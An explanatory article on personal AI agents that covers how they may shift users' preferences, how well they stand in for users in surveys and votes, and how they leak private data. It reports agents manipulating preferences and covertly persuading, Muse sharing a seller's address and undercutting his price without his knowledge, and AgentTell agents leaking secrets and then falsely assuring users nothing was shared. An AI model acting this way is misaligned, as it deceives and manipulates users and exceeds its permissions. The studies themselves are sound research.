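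Ana's case shows how much this choice matters. Suppose her neighbours ask to hold one party a month for a year. Each party is worth −8 euros to Ana while she minds the noise, but would be worth 2 euros in goodwill if she didn't. The agent can refuse every party, or accept them all and, after the first, persuade her not to mind the noise.

| Whose preferences count | Refuse every party | Accept them and talk Ana round |
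|---|---|---|
| Ana's at the start of the year | 0 | 12 × (−8) = −96 |
| Ana's at the time of each party | 0 | −8 + 11 × 2 = 14 |
| Ana's at the end of the year | 0 | 12 × 2 = 24 |

In this case, only judging by Ana's earlier preferences protects her from the agent, but it also prevents the agent from following changes she makes herself. An agent that judges by her January preferences will keep refusing the parties in July, even if the baby has begun to sleep through the night and Ana would now enjoy them.

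Carroll and colleagues give examples in which each choice goes wrong. In one, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that aims to satisfy her later preferences might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then end up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

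Bob initially doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he came to believe them. An assistant that adds up his reactions as they happen loses 100 points the first time it shows him such material, then gains 100 each time after that. Over three or more steps the total is positive, so turning him into a conspiracy theorist is the best plan. An assistant that judges by his earlier preferences will keep him a conspiracy theorist if he already was one when it first learned those preferences. If he loses interest, it will try to get him interested again.

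Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If the assistant goes by his earlier preferences, it should encourage him to become a poet and remain one, although he will hate the life once he is one.

The paper compares eight rules and finds a problem with each. An assistant that considers only the next step may still show users clickbait, which pleases them briefly but later reduces their trust in the assistant. Another rule is to judge the assistant's actions by the preferences a user would have developed without it, but this would prevent it from helping the user improve on those preferences, which is the purpose of a therapy chatbot.

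The most cautious rule permits a plan π only if it is at least as good as doing nothing from every state of mind that the user could reach:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

EU is the expected total reward. Persuading Ana to change her mind fails this test because the result scores −96 by her January preferences. Accepting six parties after July also fails, at −48, although nobody has manipulated her. For Bob, doing nothing is the only plan that passes. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious agents or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. They also point out that people often help each other acceptably without a general theory of how to treat someone who changes.

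The problem can arise even if nobody intends it. In PAHF's theory, for example, an action is an error when it differs from what the user wants at that moment. An agent trained over many months to minimize these errors could do so by learning what Ana wants or by getting her to want what it already does. A commercial motive makes this more worrying. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that gradually shifts users' wishes toward its own ends while appearing to serve them. If Meta earns a commission on purchases, a user whom Muse has taught to enjoy shopping could appear well served.

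### Whether preferences are the right target

Some researchers respond that an agent shouldn't treat satisfying preferences as its goal at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. Ana objects to late music because she is concerned about the baby's sleep, and she also wants to be a good neighbour. An agent that knows these reasons can work out that she might happily accept a party while she and the baby are away, which it couldn't infer from the entry "no late music" alone.

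An agent could aim for what the user would want with better information and more time to think. This works when the user is mistaken about facts, such as how far sound carries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it fails when a person's values change, because the new values aren't necessarily better informed than the old ones. Becoming a parent may change someone's values in this way.

They propose that a general assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant. It would admit uncertainty about what the user wants and help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It would also let the user's values develop without manipulating them, and respect other people. They leave society to settle these standards in detail. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also criticizes current training methods for treating preferences as static and much the same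 for everyone.

An agent still needs specific guidance. When a neighbour asks whether the music may go on until two, the agent can't work out Ana's answer from "be a good assistant". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely agree with this. They think it is reasonable to learn and optimise a person's preferences in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality. They also say that a general assistant would have to learn each user's preferences.

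A personal agent can therefore combine the two positions. It can use its current estimate of Ana's preferences to decide whether to accept a party, while the standards of a good assistant limit how it may affect those preferences. For instance, it may tell her that the neighbours have moved their loudspeakers, but it may not hide how late the last party ended. Kanwal and Tran similarly want designers to regulate how AI systems influence preferences, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection.

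### How far an assistant can move its user

The best evidence on persuasion by a person's everyday assistant comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, and had registered voters in three American states use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to two groups for another eight weeks. Some used a version that quietly argued against their opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The rest used an ordinary assistant, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

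Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on a more sensitive three-question scale was small but detectable, at 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points and the scale by 0.36 standard deviations.

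The covert version raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it come up. This doesn't fully explain the gap, since the estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a whole conversation. Users of the covert version also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

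These results are reassuring about occasional hints in a chatbot, but a personal agent has more opportunities to influence its user. Its job includes dealing with Ana's neighbours, so it can bring them up itself. It also chooses which offers and complaints she sees, and the experiment didn't test that form of influence. But people may be harder to persuade about noise that keeps them awake than about a policy they seldom think about. The researchers chose basic income partly because they expected opinions on it to be easy to move. They also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward, so some of those 21 points may fade.

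Open persuasion can affect behaviour as well as opinions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. An agent that openly argues for a purchase may therefore be a greater risk than one that drops hints, although the user at least knows it is arguing.

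Requiring accuracy removes some of the danger. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that chatbots allowed to lie could strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Telling the chatbots to give only accurate information made them much less able to mislead people, and later corrections reversed the false beliefs they had produced. But Ana's agent could still be selective, since every sentence in its flattering summaries of the parties could be true.

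### Rules for updating a profile

None of this gives an agent a formula for deciding which changes are legitimate, but its designers can make wrong updates easier to detect and reverse. They can start with structured records that keep replaced entries, and add two dates to each, for when the preference held and when the agent learned of it. Ana's view on music might then look like this:

| Entry | In force | Agent learned of it | Reason and next check |
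|---|---|---|---|
| Late music on Saturdays is fine | January to April | Her message of 9 January | No reason given |
| No late music on Saturdays | From the birth in April | Her message of 12 May | It wakes the baby; ask again in October |

The separate dates show that the agent's answers in February were right and that the party it accepted in May was a mistake. The agent can use the reason for the change to decide when to check again, such as when the baby is likely to be sleeping through the night. Old versions of the profile also help the agent notice slow changes. Each step may look too small to question, but a comparison with last year's profile can show that Ana has gone from one late party a month to four. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, about a fifth of the successful tampering consisted of small shifts repeated over many turns, which are hard to distinguish from a gradual change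 of mind.

The agent should confirm a change with the user if it is large, costs money, affects other people or would be hard to undo. It can usually act on a request for more caution at once. For example, if a message says that Ana wants fewer parties, the agent can stop accepting new ones while it checks with her. But if the message says that she now accepts music every night until two, the agent should wait for her answer. It should ask at a calm moment and in neutral words, because the wording can change the answer. The same person may reply differently to "Should I keep refusing late parties?" and "Would you like to be more relaxed about parties?"

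A user's confirmation is weaker evidence if the agent helped cause the change. The agent should therefore log what it told or showed the user beforehand, and include the strongest facts against the change when it asks for confirmation. For Ana, it would list when each party actually ended. By default, the agent shouldn't try to change a user's preferences unless the user asks for advice. This would also suit the 18% of respondents in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) who opposed AI that tries to influence its users. If a change would earn the agent's supplier money, the agent should say so when it asks the user to confirm.

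A user who wants protection from their own later wishes, as Alice does, can decide in advance how to lift it. On the first day, the assistant could ask her whether a later request for fast food should take effect immediately, after an hour, or the next morning. She can still change this rule later.

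## Testing whether the agent speaks for its user

An agent can keep a careful profile, with dates and reasons, and still give answers that its user would not have given. Ana may never see a survey answer or a vote that her agent submitted in her name. Many of the tests described so far, including the PAHF experiments, can't show how often agents give such wrong answers, because a program played the user. Researchers have to ask real people to find out whether an agent can stand in for them.

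### A test for one user

The method comes from research on digital twins. A digital twin is a model given data about one person in order to predict that person's answers. Ana's agent could take the same kind of test:

1. A tester picks questions like those the agent will answer for Ana, say 40 about parties, parking and shared rides, and removes her answers to them from a copy of her profile.
2. Ana answers the questions alone, before seeing anything the agent has written.
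3. The agent answers them from the copied profile, without access to her answers.
4. Two weeks later, Ana answers again without looking at what she said before.
5. The same language model answers once more, knowing only demographic facts about her, such as her age, education and income.

If the tester left Ana's answers in the profile, the test would only show that the agent can look them up. The second round measures how consistent Ana's own answers are. Two weeks is a compromise, since by then she will have forgotten many of her answers but is unlikely to have changed many of her views. The last step shows how much of the agreement comes from knowing Ana rather than from knowing what people like her tend to say.

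Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, did most of this with 2,058 adults in the United States. Participants answered 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other matters. After a two-week break they answered 88 of the questions again, and the researchers withheld those 88 from the twins. They scored each answer by its distance from the person's own:

accuracy = 1 − |a − b| / range

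Here, a is the person's answer and b is the twin's. If Ana rates a party 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin rates it 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A yes-or-no question scores either 1 or 0.

The twins averaged about 72%, while the participants matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time by the same measure. Normalised accuracy is the first figure divided by the second:

0.72 / 0.82 ≈ 0.88

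The division adjusts for people's inconsistency, because no agent can reliably predict answers that change when its user is asked again two weeks later.

Normalised accuracy can exceed 1, so a score of 0.88 doesn't mean that the agent is 88% of the way to perfection. Suppose Ana has a usual answer to each yes-or-no question and gives it 90% of the time. She gives the usual answer in both rounds 81% of the time and the unusual one in both rounds 1% of the time, so her two rounds agree 82% of the time. An agent that always gave her usual answer would match 90% of her first-round answers, for a normalised accuracy of 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10.

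The score can also rise without the agent improving. If Ana has her baby between the two rounds and her self-agreement drops to 72%, an agent that agreed with her 72% of the time in the first round now scores a perfect 1.0. The tester should report both percentages as well as the ratio, and repeat the test after a major event. When one person answers 40 yes-or-no questions, a score of 72% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the test can identify a very poor agent but can't rank two similar ones.

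### What a stranger's agent would score

Several of the same researchers then gave their twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and the sharing of misinformation. The twins ran on GPT-4.1. The table compares them with the same model given less information, and with random answers. Accuracy is not normalised here. The correlation shows how well the answers distinguish people who score high on a question from people who score low.

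| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using the person's answers to more than 500 questions improved accuracy by 0.002 over using demographics, a difference that could be due to chance. Random answers scored 0.629 because the accuracy formula gives partial credit for near misses, so an accuracy of 0.75 is only about 0.12 better than answering at random.

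The full profile did improve the correlation, though it remained low. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, missing each by one point. Given their full profiles, it might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but still misses each by one point. The correct order would be useful to a researcher who wants to know which people feel less in control, but a personal agent has to get its own user's answer right.

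Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed both sets of data and compared the twins with a simpler method, which predicted each participant's answer to a question by averaging the other participants' answers. Although this method treated everyone alike, it reached 92.6% of the participants' own consistency on the original Twin-2K-500 test, while the twins reached 89.0%.

Suppose Ana gives the same answer as most people to 30 of 40 test questions. An agent that always gives the most common answer gets 30 right without using any information about her. A second agent also gets 30 right, but it does so by matching 24 of her common answers and 6 of her 10 unusual ones, so it has learned something about Ana in particular. The tester should therefore count the unusual answers separately, since they are the ones for which she most needs an agent of her own.

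Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions to estimate that 61% of the variation in how people differ from the average is stable rather than random. Most of this stable part is specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people but dislikes coriander. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. One direct answer from Ana about music on Saturdays may therefore predict that preference better than hundreds of her answers about other things.

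### Why interviews did better

Other researchers have reported much better results. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also completed surveys, then repeated them two weeks later. In the study's late-2026 revision, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion, family and work. Only exact matches counted. The last column shows each score divided by how consistently the participants answered the two times.

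| Source of the predicted answer | Exact matches | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 0.44 |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Here the personal information clearly helped. A way to express the gain is to measure how much of the distance between the demographic model and the participants' own consistency the fuller profile covers:

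(72.8 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4) = 0.65

With the average answer as the baseline, the same calculation gives about −0.5 for Twin-2K-500, because the twins did worse than that baseline. The two studies had looked similar on normalised accuracy, at 0.92 and 0.88.

Part of the difference from Peng and colleagues' results comes from the scoring, because counting only exact matches allows a wider gap between a guess and a good answer. The newer model may also have helped, although Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and accuracy hardly improved. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the interview study found a normalised accuracy of 0.86 with interviews and surveys, against 0.74 with demographics.

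The most important difference is probably how closely the profile's contents matched the test questions. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the interviews still contained direct answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Peng and colleagues asked mostly about situations that the earlier questions had not covered.

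Results within single studies fit this explanation. In five economic games played for real money, Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys didn't improve accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographics alone. The twins that Ahn and colleagues examined captured far more of people's individual views on ten policy questions than on 29 other questions, although differences between people were about equally stable in both sets. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that a small set of relevant answers predicted personality almost as well as the full record. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from a long-running German household survey and tested them on other questions from the same survey. Their best correlation was 0.59, about three times the figure in the 19 new studies.

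Personal agents often learn from emails, messages and other material that wasn't collected for that purpose, and the evidence that this works is less encouraging. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's social-media posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The answers were not consistently better with the posts than without them, and the models did worst on people with very high or very low scores. The study used GPT-4 and other older models, so current ones might do better.

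Three of the researchers on the interview study co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, but they designed the study and collected the data first. Their results are compatible with those of Peng and colleagues, because a twin can do well on questions close to what it knows about a person and no better than a stereotype on others.

So a single overall score can't show which questions Ana's agent may answer alone. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) makes a similar point about research: predicting withheld answers well doesn't establish how many people a study can avoid asking. If Ana's agent clearly beats the demographic model on parking but not on noise, it could answer for her about parking and ask her about noise. Her constraints need a separate pass-or-fail test.

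### The same answer or the same outcome

Matching a user's answers may be the wrong goal for an agent that takes part in a group decision. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) proposes judging the agent by the group's outcome instead. An agent represents Ana faithfully if the outcome is as good for everyone involved as it would have been if she had taken part herself.

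They argue that matching answers is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because many differences don't affect the group's decision. Ana might write "fine by me until one" and her agent "I have no objection to music before 1 a.m.", and the neighbours would decide the same thing. It is too lenient because a small mismatch early in a discussion can change what others say next, and the errors can build up. An agent that behaved exactly like Ana in every situation would pass either test, but one that is only close to her on average might not.

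Their measure of how far agents fall short is

max over τ and Q of L(E[Q(ω*)], E[Q(ω̃)])

The decision procedure is τ, for example a majority vote. The outcome is ω* if people take part themselves and ω̃ if agents replace some or all of them. Q gives the value of an outcome to each participant, E is the average over chance, and L measures the difference between the two results. The score is the maximum of L over the procedures and values that the tester considers, so a perfect score is zero and the agents have to do well even in the least favourable case.

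Suppose the 200 households in Ana's block vote on late music, and 110 would vote against it and 90 for it. The two standards can then disagree:

| Agents' errors | Votes that match the user's | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 110 to 90 against |
| One opponent's agent votes yes | 99.5% | 109 to 91 against |
| Six errors in each direction | 94% | 110 to 90 against |
| Twelve opponents' agents vote yes | 94% | 102 to 98 in favour |

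In the last two rows, the agents match their users equally often, but the result changes only when their errors are in the same direction. The second row shows that judging by outcomes can miss an agent's error. If Ana is the one opponent whose agent votes yes, the agent has misstated her view without changing the group's decision. The maximum in the formula helps catch this error only if the tester includes procedures in which her answer matters, such as a rule that lets any household veto a party.

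Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea with data from groups of three to five people in Britain who had discussed political questions in writing. Each person gave an opinion, a language model drafted a group statement, each person criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers trained other models to write the criticisms for the participants. Replacing everyone's criticisms with ones from models without this training made the final statement noticeably less agreeable to participants, while using the trained models' criticisms made it little or no less agreeable.

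Replacing only one person's criticism changed the final statement much less, even when the substitute was poor. The researchers observed that the mediating model tends to disregard criticisms unlike the rest. A procedure that ignores an unusual participant will also hide the faults of that person's agent. The participants also never judged the new statements; another model estimated how far they would agree. Jarrett and colleagues call for human validation and say they built their agents for simulation, not to replace people in real decisions.

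### Agents that sound alike

Habermolt, described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), is a public website where agents take part in discussions for real users. The agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a text file. It looks through the open discussions at intervals the user sets and joins those for which it judges it has enough information. It then writes a short opinion in the user's name and ranks the statements the group might adopt, and it can also propose one. The site combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements to find a winner. When a user sends the agent to a particular discussion, it first interviews them about the topic.

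Discussions have no fixed end. When someone adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking. Until an agent next reviews its user's ranking, the new statement has a position that neither the agent nor the user chose.

By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, using a score that is higher for texts closer in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, and opinions written after a topic interview averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 independently written opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar, at 0.747.

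Similar opinions are only indirect evidence of misrepresentation, because users may agree with each other, and only 33 of the opinions followed a topic interview. But longer profiles didn't make opinions more distinctive, and if anything were associated with slightly more similar ones. This would be expected if general information about a user seldom determines their answer to a particular question, so that the language model gives its own usual answer instead.

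Peng and colleagues found the same tendency when they compared twins with the people they represented. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers of the model with no profile than to those of their human counterparts. Fuller and more relevant profiles can bring a simulation closer to the person than to the generic model. Park and colleagues' demographic simulations agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Simulations that used interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

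Shared errors matter more for groups than for individuals, as the vote on late music illustrates, and they can be biased in ways users would object to. In the 19 studies, the twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than the people they represented, and saw targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on their privacy. Agents with that bias could consent, on behalf of a whole block, to data collection that many residents would refuse.

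Habermolt lets users edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, but of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and some may never have looked. Each week, the site emails users about the action most likely to misrepresent them. A language model picks this action by comparing what the agent did with the agent's stored memory, so it can't easily catch an error that is already in the memory.

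When a user revises an opinion, the site can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the user changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user. They also point out that a correction affects only future opinions, so the user has to find and fix similar mistakes in earlier discussions one at a time. The more active the agent is, the more mistakes there are to fix.

### Trusting an agent one has helped to build

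Agents might represent users better if users helped to build them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) tried this with 12 people in Britain, focusing on home energy. Each participant completed a survey, and GPT-5 used the responses to write a description of them. In an interview, participants corrected their descriptions, answered three test questions, and compared their answers with their agents'. When the answers clearly differed, Fell updated the description with the participant's comments and ran the test again. Participants and agents later answered a new set of questions separately.

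Ten of the 12 users strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. But when users and agents answered separately, some agents took the same side as their user on every question and others on almost none. Agents expressed strong views more often than people did and were never neutral, though people sometimes were. Agents also gave more abstract reasons, such as transparency and choice, while people mentioned a sick child or a television programme.

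The agents did worst on a proposal to charge electric cars more slowly when little renewable power is available. Whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the user opposed it. The interviews hadn't covered car charging. Users worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents wrote about benefits to the electricity grid. The agents did best where most people gave the same answer, and a generic agent would have done well there too.

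Corrections didn't always carry over to new questions. One participant opposed cheaper energy tariffs for poorer households, but the agent learned to oppose them only after the description explicitly included this view. In the later survey, the agent rejected another proposal involving such a tariff, but the participant was neutral on that proposal.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had seen their agents succeed on a few questions, often after repairs, and could not see how the agents would do on others. People also tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions of themselves as accurate (the Barnum effect), and they may be fond of something they helped to make. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. One had opposed automatic control of appliances, but realised on reading the agent's answer that they really objected to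 control by someone else.

That participant may have gained a clearer view of what they wanted, but the agreement is still hard to interpret because the agent helped form their answer more than it predicted it. Fell's figures come from 12 participants, too few to show how common overtrust is. The questions were also unfamiliar, and nobody answered them twice, so some of the disagreement may reflect views that would have changed anyway.

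### What a user's approval shows

Suppose Ana's agent drafts a reply to the residents' association, and she reads it and says, "Yes, send that." Her approval authorises the message, and if she understood it, the association can treat it as hers even if she would have written something else. Her approval doesn't extend to the agent's next message, which may concern a subject the agent knows less about.

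The user's approval of the agent's answer is weaker evidence of what she would have said unprompted. To learn that, the tester has to record her answer before she sees the agent's, as in the two-week test. The tester learns more from a rejection than from an approval, because the pressures Fell describes mostly push users towards accepting what they read. Silence is even weaker evidence than approval, since she may not have read the answer.

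To test whether Ana's approval reflects only general satisfaction, the tester could show her pairs of unlabelled answers, one from her agent and one from a neighbour's, and ask which sounds more like her. If she picks the neighbour's just as often, her approval of her own agent is no sign that it knows her. Ahn and colleagues made a similar comparison without asking anyone to choose. When they swapped the twins' predictions between participants, the share of individual differences that the predictions explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing, so the twins did contain some personal information, though not much.

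No single user can see an error that many agents share. Ana and each of her neighbours might find their own agent's vote reasonable, even though the agents as a group vote yes too often. The association could check by asking 30 randomly chosen households to vote for themselves before they see their agents' votes. In the example where twelve agents wrongly voted yes, such a sample would contain about two of the errors on average. Two errors could alert the association to a problem but would not be enough to settle a vote of 102 to 98, so the residents would have to vote again themselves.

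## Deciding who may see the user's preferences

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse sell his computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, he learned that a stranger had come to his house late at night to buy it. In *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Grantham-Philips (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Muse had accepted the buyer's offer, given out Robb's home address for the pickup, and written "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer arrived, all without Robb's knowledge. Muse also apparently suggested to a buyer of another item that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error that Meta acknowledged.

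Robb traced the disclosure of his pickup address to a permission he gave when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained the address. He had chosen "always allow", assuming that Muse would still check with him before it accepted an offer or told anyone where he lived. But the permission covered only whether Muse could use the account. It didn't specify when Muse could share his address or with whom.

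An agent's user has to consider three groups of people. The company that runs the agent may be able to see everything the agent has stored. The other party to a deal, such as Robb's buyer, needs to know only a little of it. Friends, relatives and neighbours appear in the user's messages, often without having agreed to let an agent read about them. Each group calls for different protection. For example, encryption that kept Meta's staff from reading Robb's address would not have stopped Muse from sending it to the buyer.

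### Contextual integrity

A courier needs Ana's postal address, but someone answering her question about a product usually doesn't. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) uses this example to explain contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this theory, privacy means that information moves in ways that suit the situation, not that it stays secret. Five elements describe each movement, and the table applies them to Robb's address.

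| Element | As Robb expected | As it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Muse, for Robb | Muse, for Robb |
| Recipient | A buyer he had approved | A buyer he had never heard of |
| Subject | Robb, and anyone living with him | The same |
| Type of information | Home address | Home address |
| Terms | After he agreed to the sale | When the buyer asked |

The address was equally sensitive in both cases, and sellers routinely give theirs to buyers. The recipient and the terms were wrong, and a list of sensitive facts would not have caught either problem. *The Claws in Plain Sight* also separates an agent's permission to read something from its permission to pass it on, but "Always allow" granted both at once. A better permission would name all five elements, for example "Muse may give my address to a buyer once I have accepted the price and confirmed a time."

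### A disclosure check

In February, Ana wants a parking space on the ground floor because the stairs tire her. Her agent is about to write to the owner of a garage. Before any message leaves, it can put five questions to the draft:

1. **Limits.** Has Ana forbidden this disclosure? Nobody outside her family may learn that she is pregnant.
2. **Need.** What must the recipient know to do their part? The owner needs a starting date and perhaps the floor, but not the reason or the 70 euros she is willing to pay.
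3. **Subject.** Does the message contain anything about another person?
4. **Terms.** How did the agent learn this, and does the new use fit? Ana put the midwife in her calendar to keep her appointments, not to support a parking request.
5. **Inference.** What could the recipient work out from the message together with what they already know?

If the agent can't answer one of these, it should ask Ana before sending anything. Four possible drafts would fare as follows:

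| Draft | Result |
|---|---|
| "Ana is pregnant and needs a ground-floor space." | Blocked, because it states the secret |
| "Ana needs a ground-floor space for medical reasons." | Blocked, because the owner doesn't need the reason and may guess the rest |
| "Ana would like a ground-floor space and can pay up to 70 euros." | Blocked, because the owner could then charge 70 euros |
| "Which spaces are free from March, on which floors and at what price?" | Sent |

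The last draft works because the agent can pick out the ground-floor spaces itself.

Two programs can share this job. One holds the whole profile and passes only what the task requires to the other, which writes to the owner. If Ana wants enough room to lift out a baby seat, the first program passes on "at least 2.7 metres wide". The second can't reveal that Ana is pregnant, however cleverly the owner asks, because it never received that information. AirGapAgent, a 2024 design, similarly limited the data an assistant could access, to protect it from apps that try to misrepresent the context of a request.

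### What requests, refusals and delays give away

Suppose the owner initially thinks there is a 5% chance that Ana is pregnant, which is odds of 1 to 19. If pregnant women ask for the ground floor four times as often as other customers, her request raises the odds to 4 to 19, or 17%. The owner then asks why she wants it, and the agent declines to answer. If it declines 90% of the time when the reason is a secret pregnancy and 10% of the time otherwise, the refusal multiplies the odds by nine, to 36 to 19, or 65%, even though every message passed a filter for the word "pregnant".

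An agent that never gives reasons for any request would leave the estimate at 17%, because its refusal would be equally likely either way. Asking for the full list of spaces would keep the estimate at 5% for a while, but the owner will eventually see which space Ana rents, and the agent can't hide that without giving up the space she wants.

Delays can reveal which subjects are sensitive, just as refusals can. If the agent normally replies within seconds but takes twenty minutes whenever it has to consult Ana about a secret, a patient questioner can notice the pattern. The agent could prevent this by settling such matters with her before the conversation starts, or by waiting equally long before every reply.

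Facts that are harmless separately can also be revealing together. *Sharing Personal Data via Incentive-based Negotiation* (Kuru, Aydogan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person's neighbourhood, which is riskier to share along with their email address, and therefore estimates risk for bundles of data instead of adding up the risk of each item. Ana's agent would need a record of what each recipient has already been told, including in earlier tasks. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) found no existing privacy benchmark that follows one agent through a series of tasks in a changing environment, so the published tests provide little evidence about this kind of gradual disclosure.

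An agent can also reveal private information through the links it clicks. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had agents learn something about a user on one website and then do an unrelated task on another. In one case, the agent looks up the user's role in a trade union and later registers the user for a community event. The event's website lets people register through one of several organisations, including the union, or independently. Although the user had told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website, agents that had read about the membership registered through the union in 90.3% of sessions. The site's operator could then see that choice in the access log.

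Across 20 kinds of secret and six models, agents revealed the secret through such choices in 61.1% of sessions. They picked the same option only 1.2% of the time when they held a different secret, so a general preference for certain options can't explain the result. Agents still revealed the secret in 57% of the sessions in which they had written in their notes that they must not share it. After 34.5% of the leaks, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing personal. Users can't rely on the agent's account, so a separate program should compare that account with the log of clicks and messages.

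Leakage depended heavily on what the agent carried over from the earlier task. When that task required the agent to use the secret, the leakage rate was 71 percentage points higher than for agents that knew nothing, compared with 32 points higher when other details were enough. This supports giving an agent only the information its current task needs.

Shahriar and colleagues recommend that agents choose the general option whenever it also completes the task. It always did in their experiment, with no disadvantage, but the websites were simple and built for the test. Real websites often offer a benefit for the revealing choice, such as the parking discount for expectant mothers. Ana's limit settles that case, but for facts she hasn't ruled out sharing, the agent needs to know what a discount is worth to her.

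### How often agents disclose too much

In early tests, chatbots mostly answered questions about privacy or wrote a single message. *Loyal Agents* (2026) cites earlier findings that GPT-4 revealed private information in unsuitable contexts 39% of the time in ConfAIde, and that there were substantial leaks when models acted as agents in the later PrivacyLens tests. In newer tests, agents work through whole tasks with email, calendars and other applications.

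The largest of these is in *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In one of its 936 tasks, a recruiter asks the agent to update a hiring manager about a candidate. The agent finds a sensitive background check among the documents and includes it in the update. The researchers counted an item as a leak only if a language model objected to sharing it from each of three points of view, one of them fairly relaxed about privacy. They also checked the disclosure against a privacy law or regulation. The agents received none of these rules. The table shows six of the twelve agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it.

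| Agent | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
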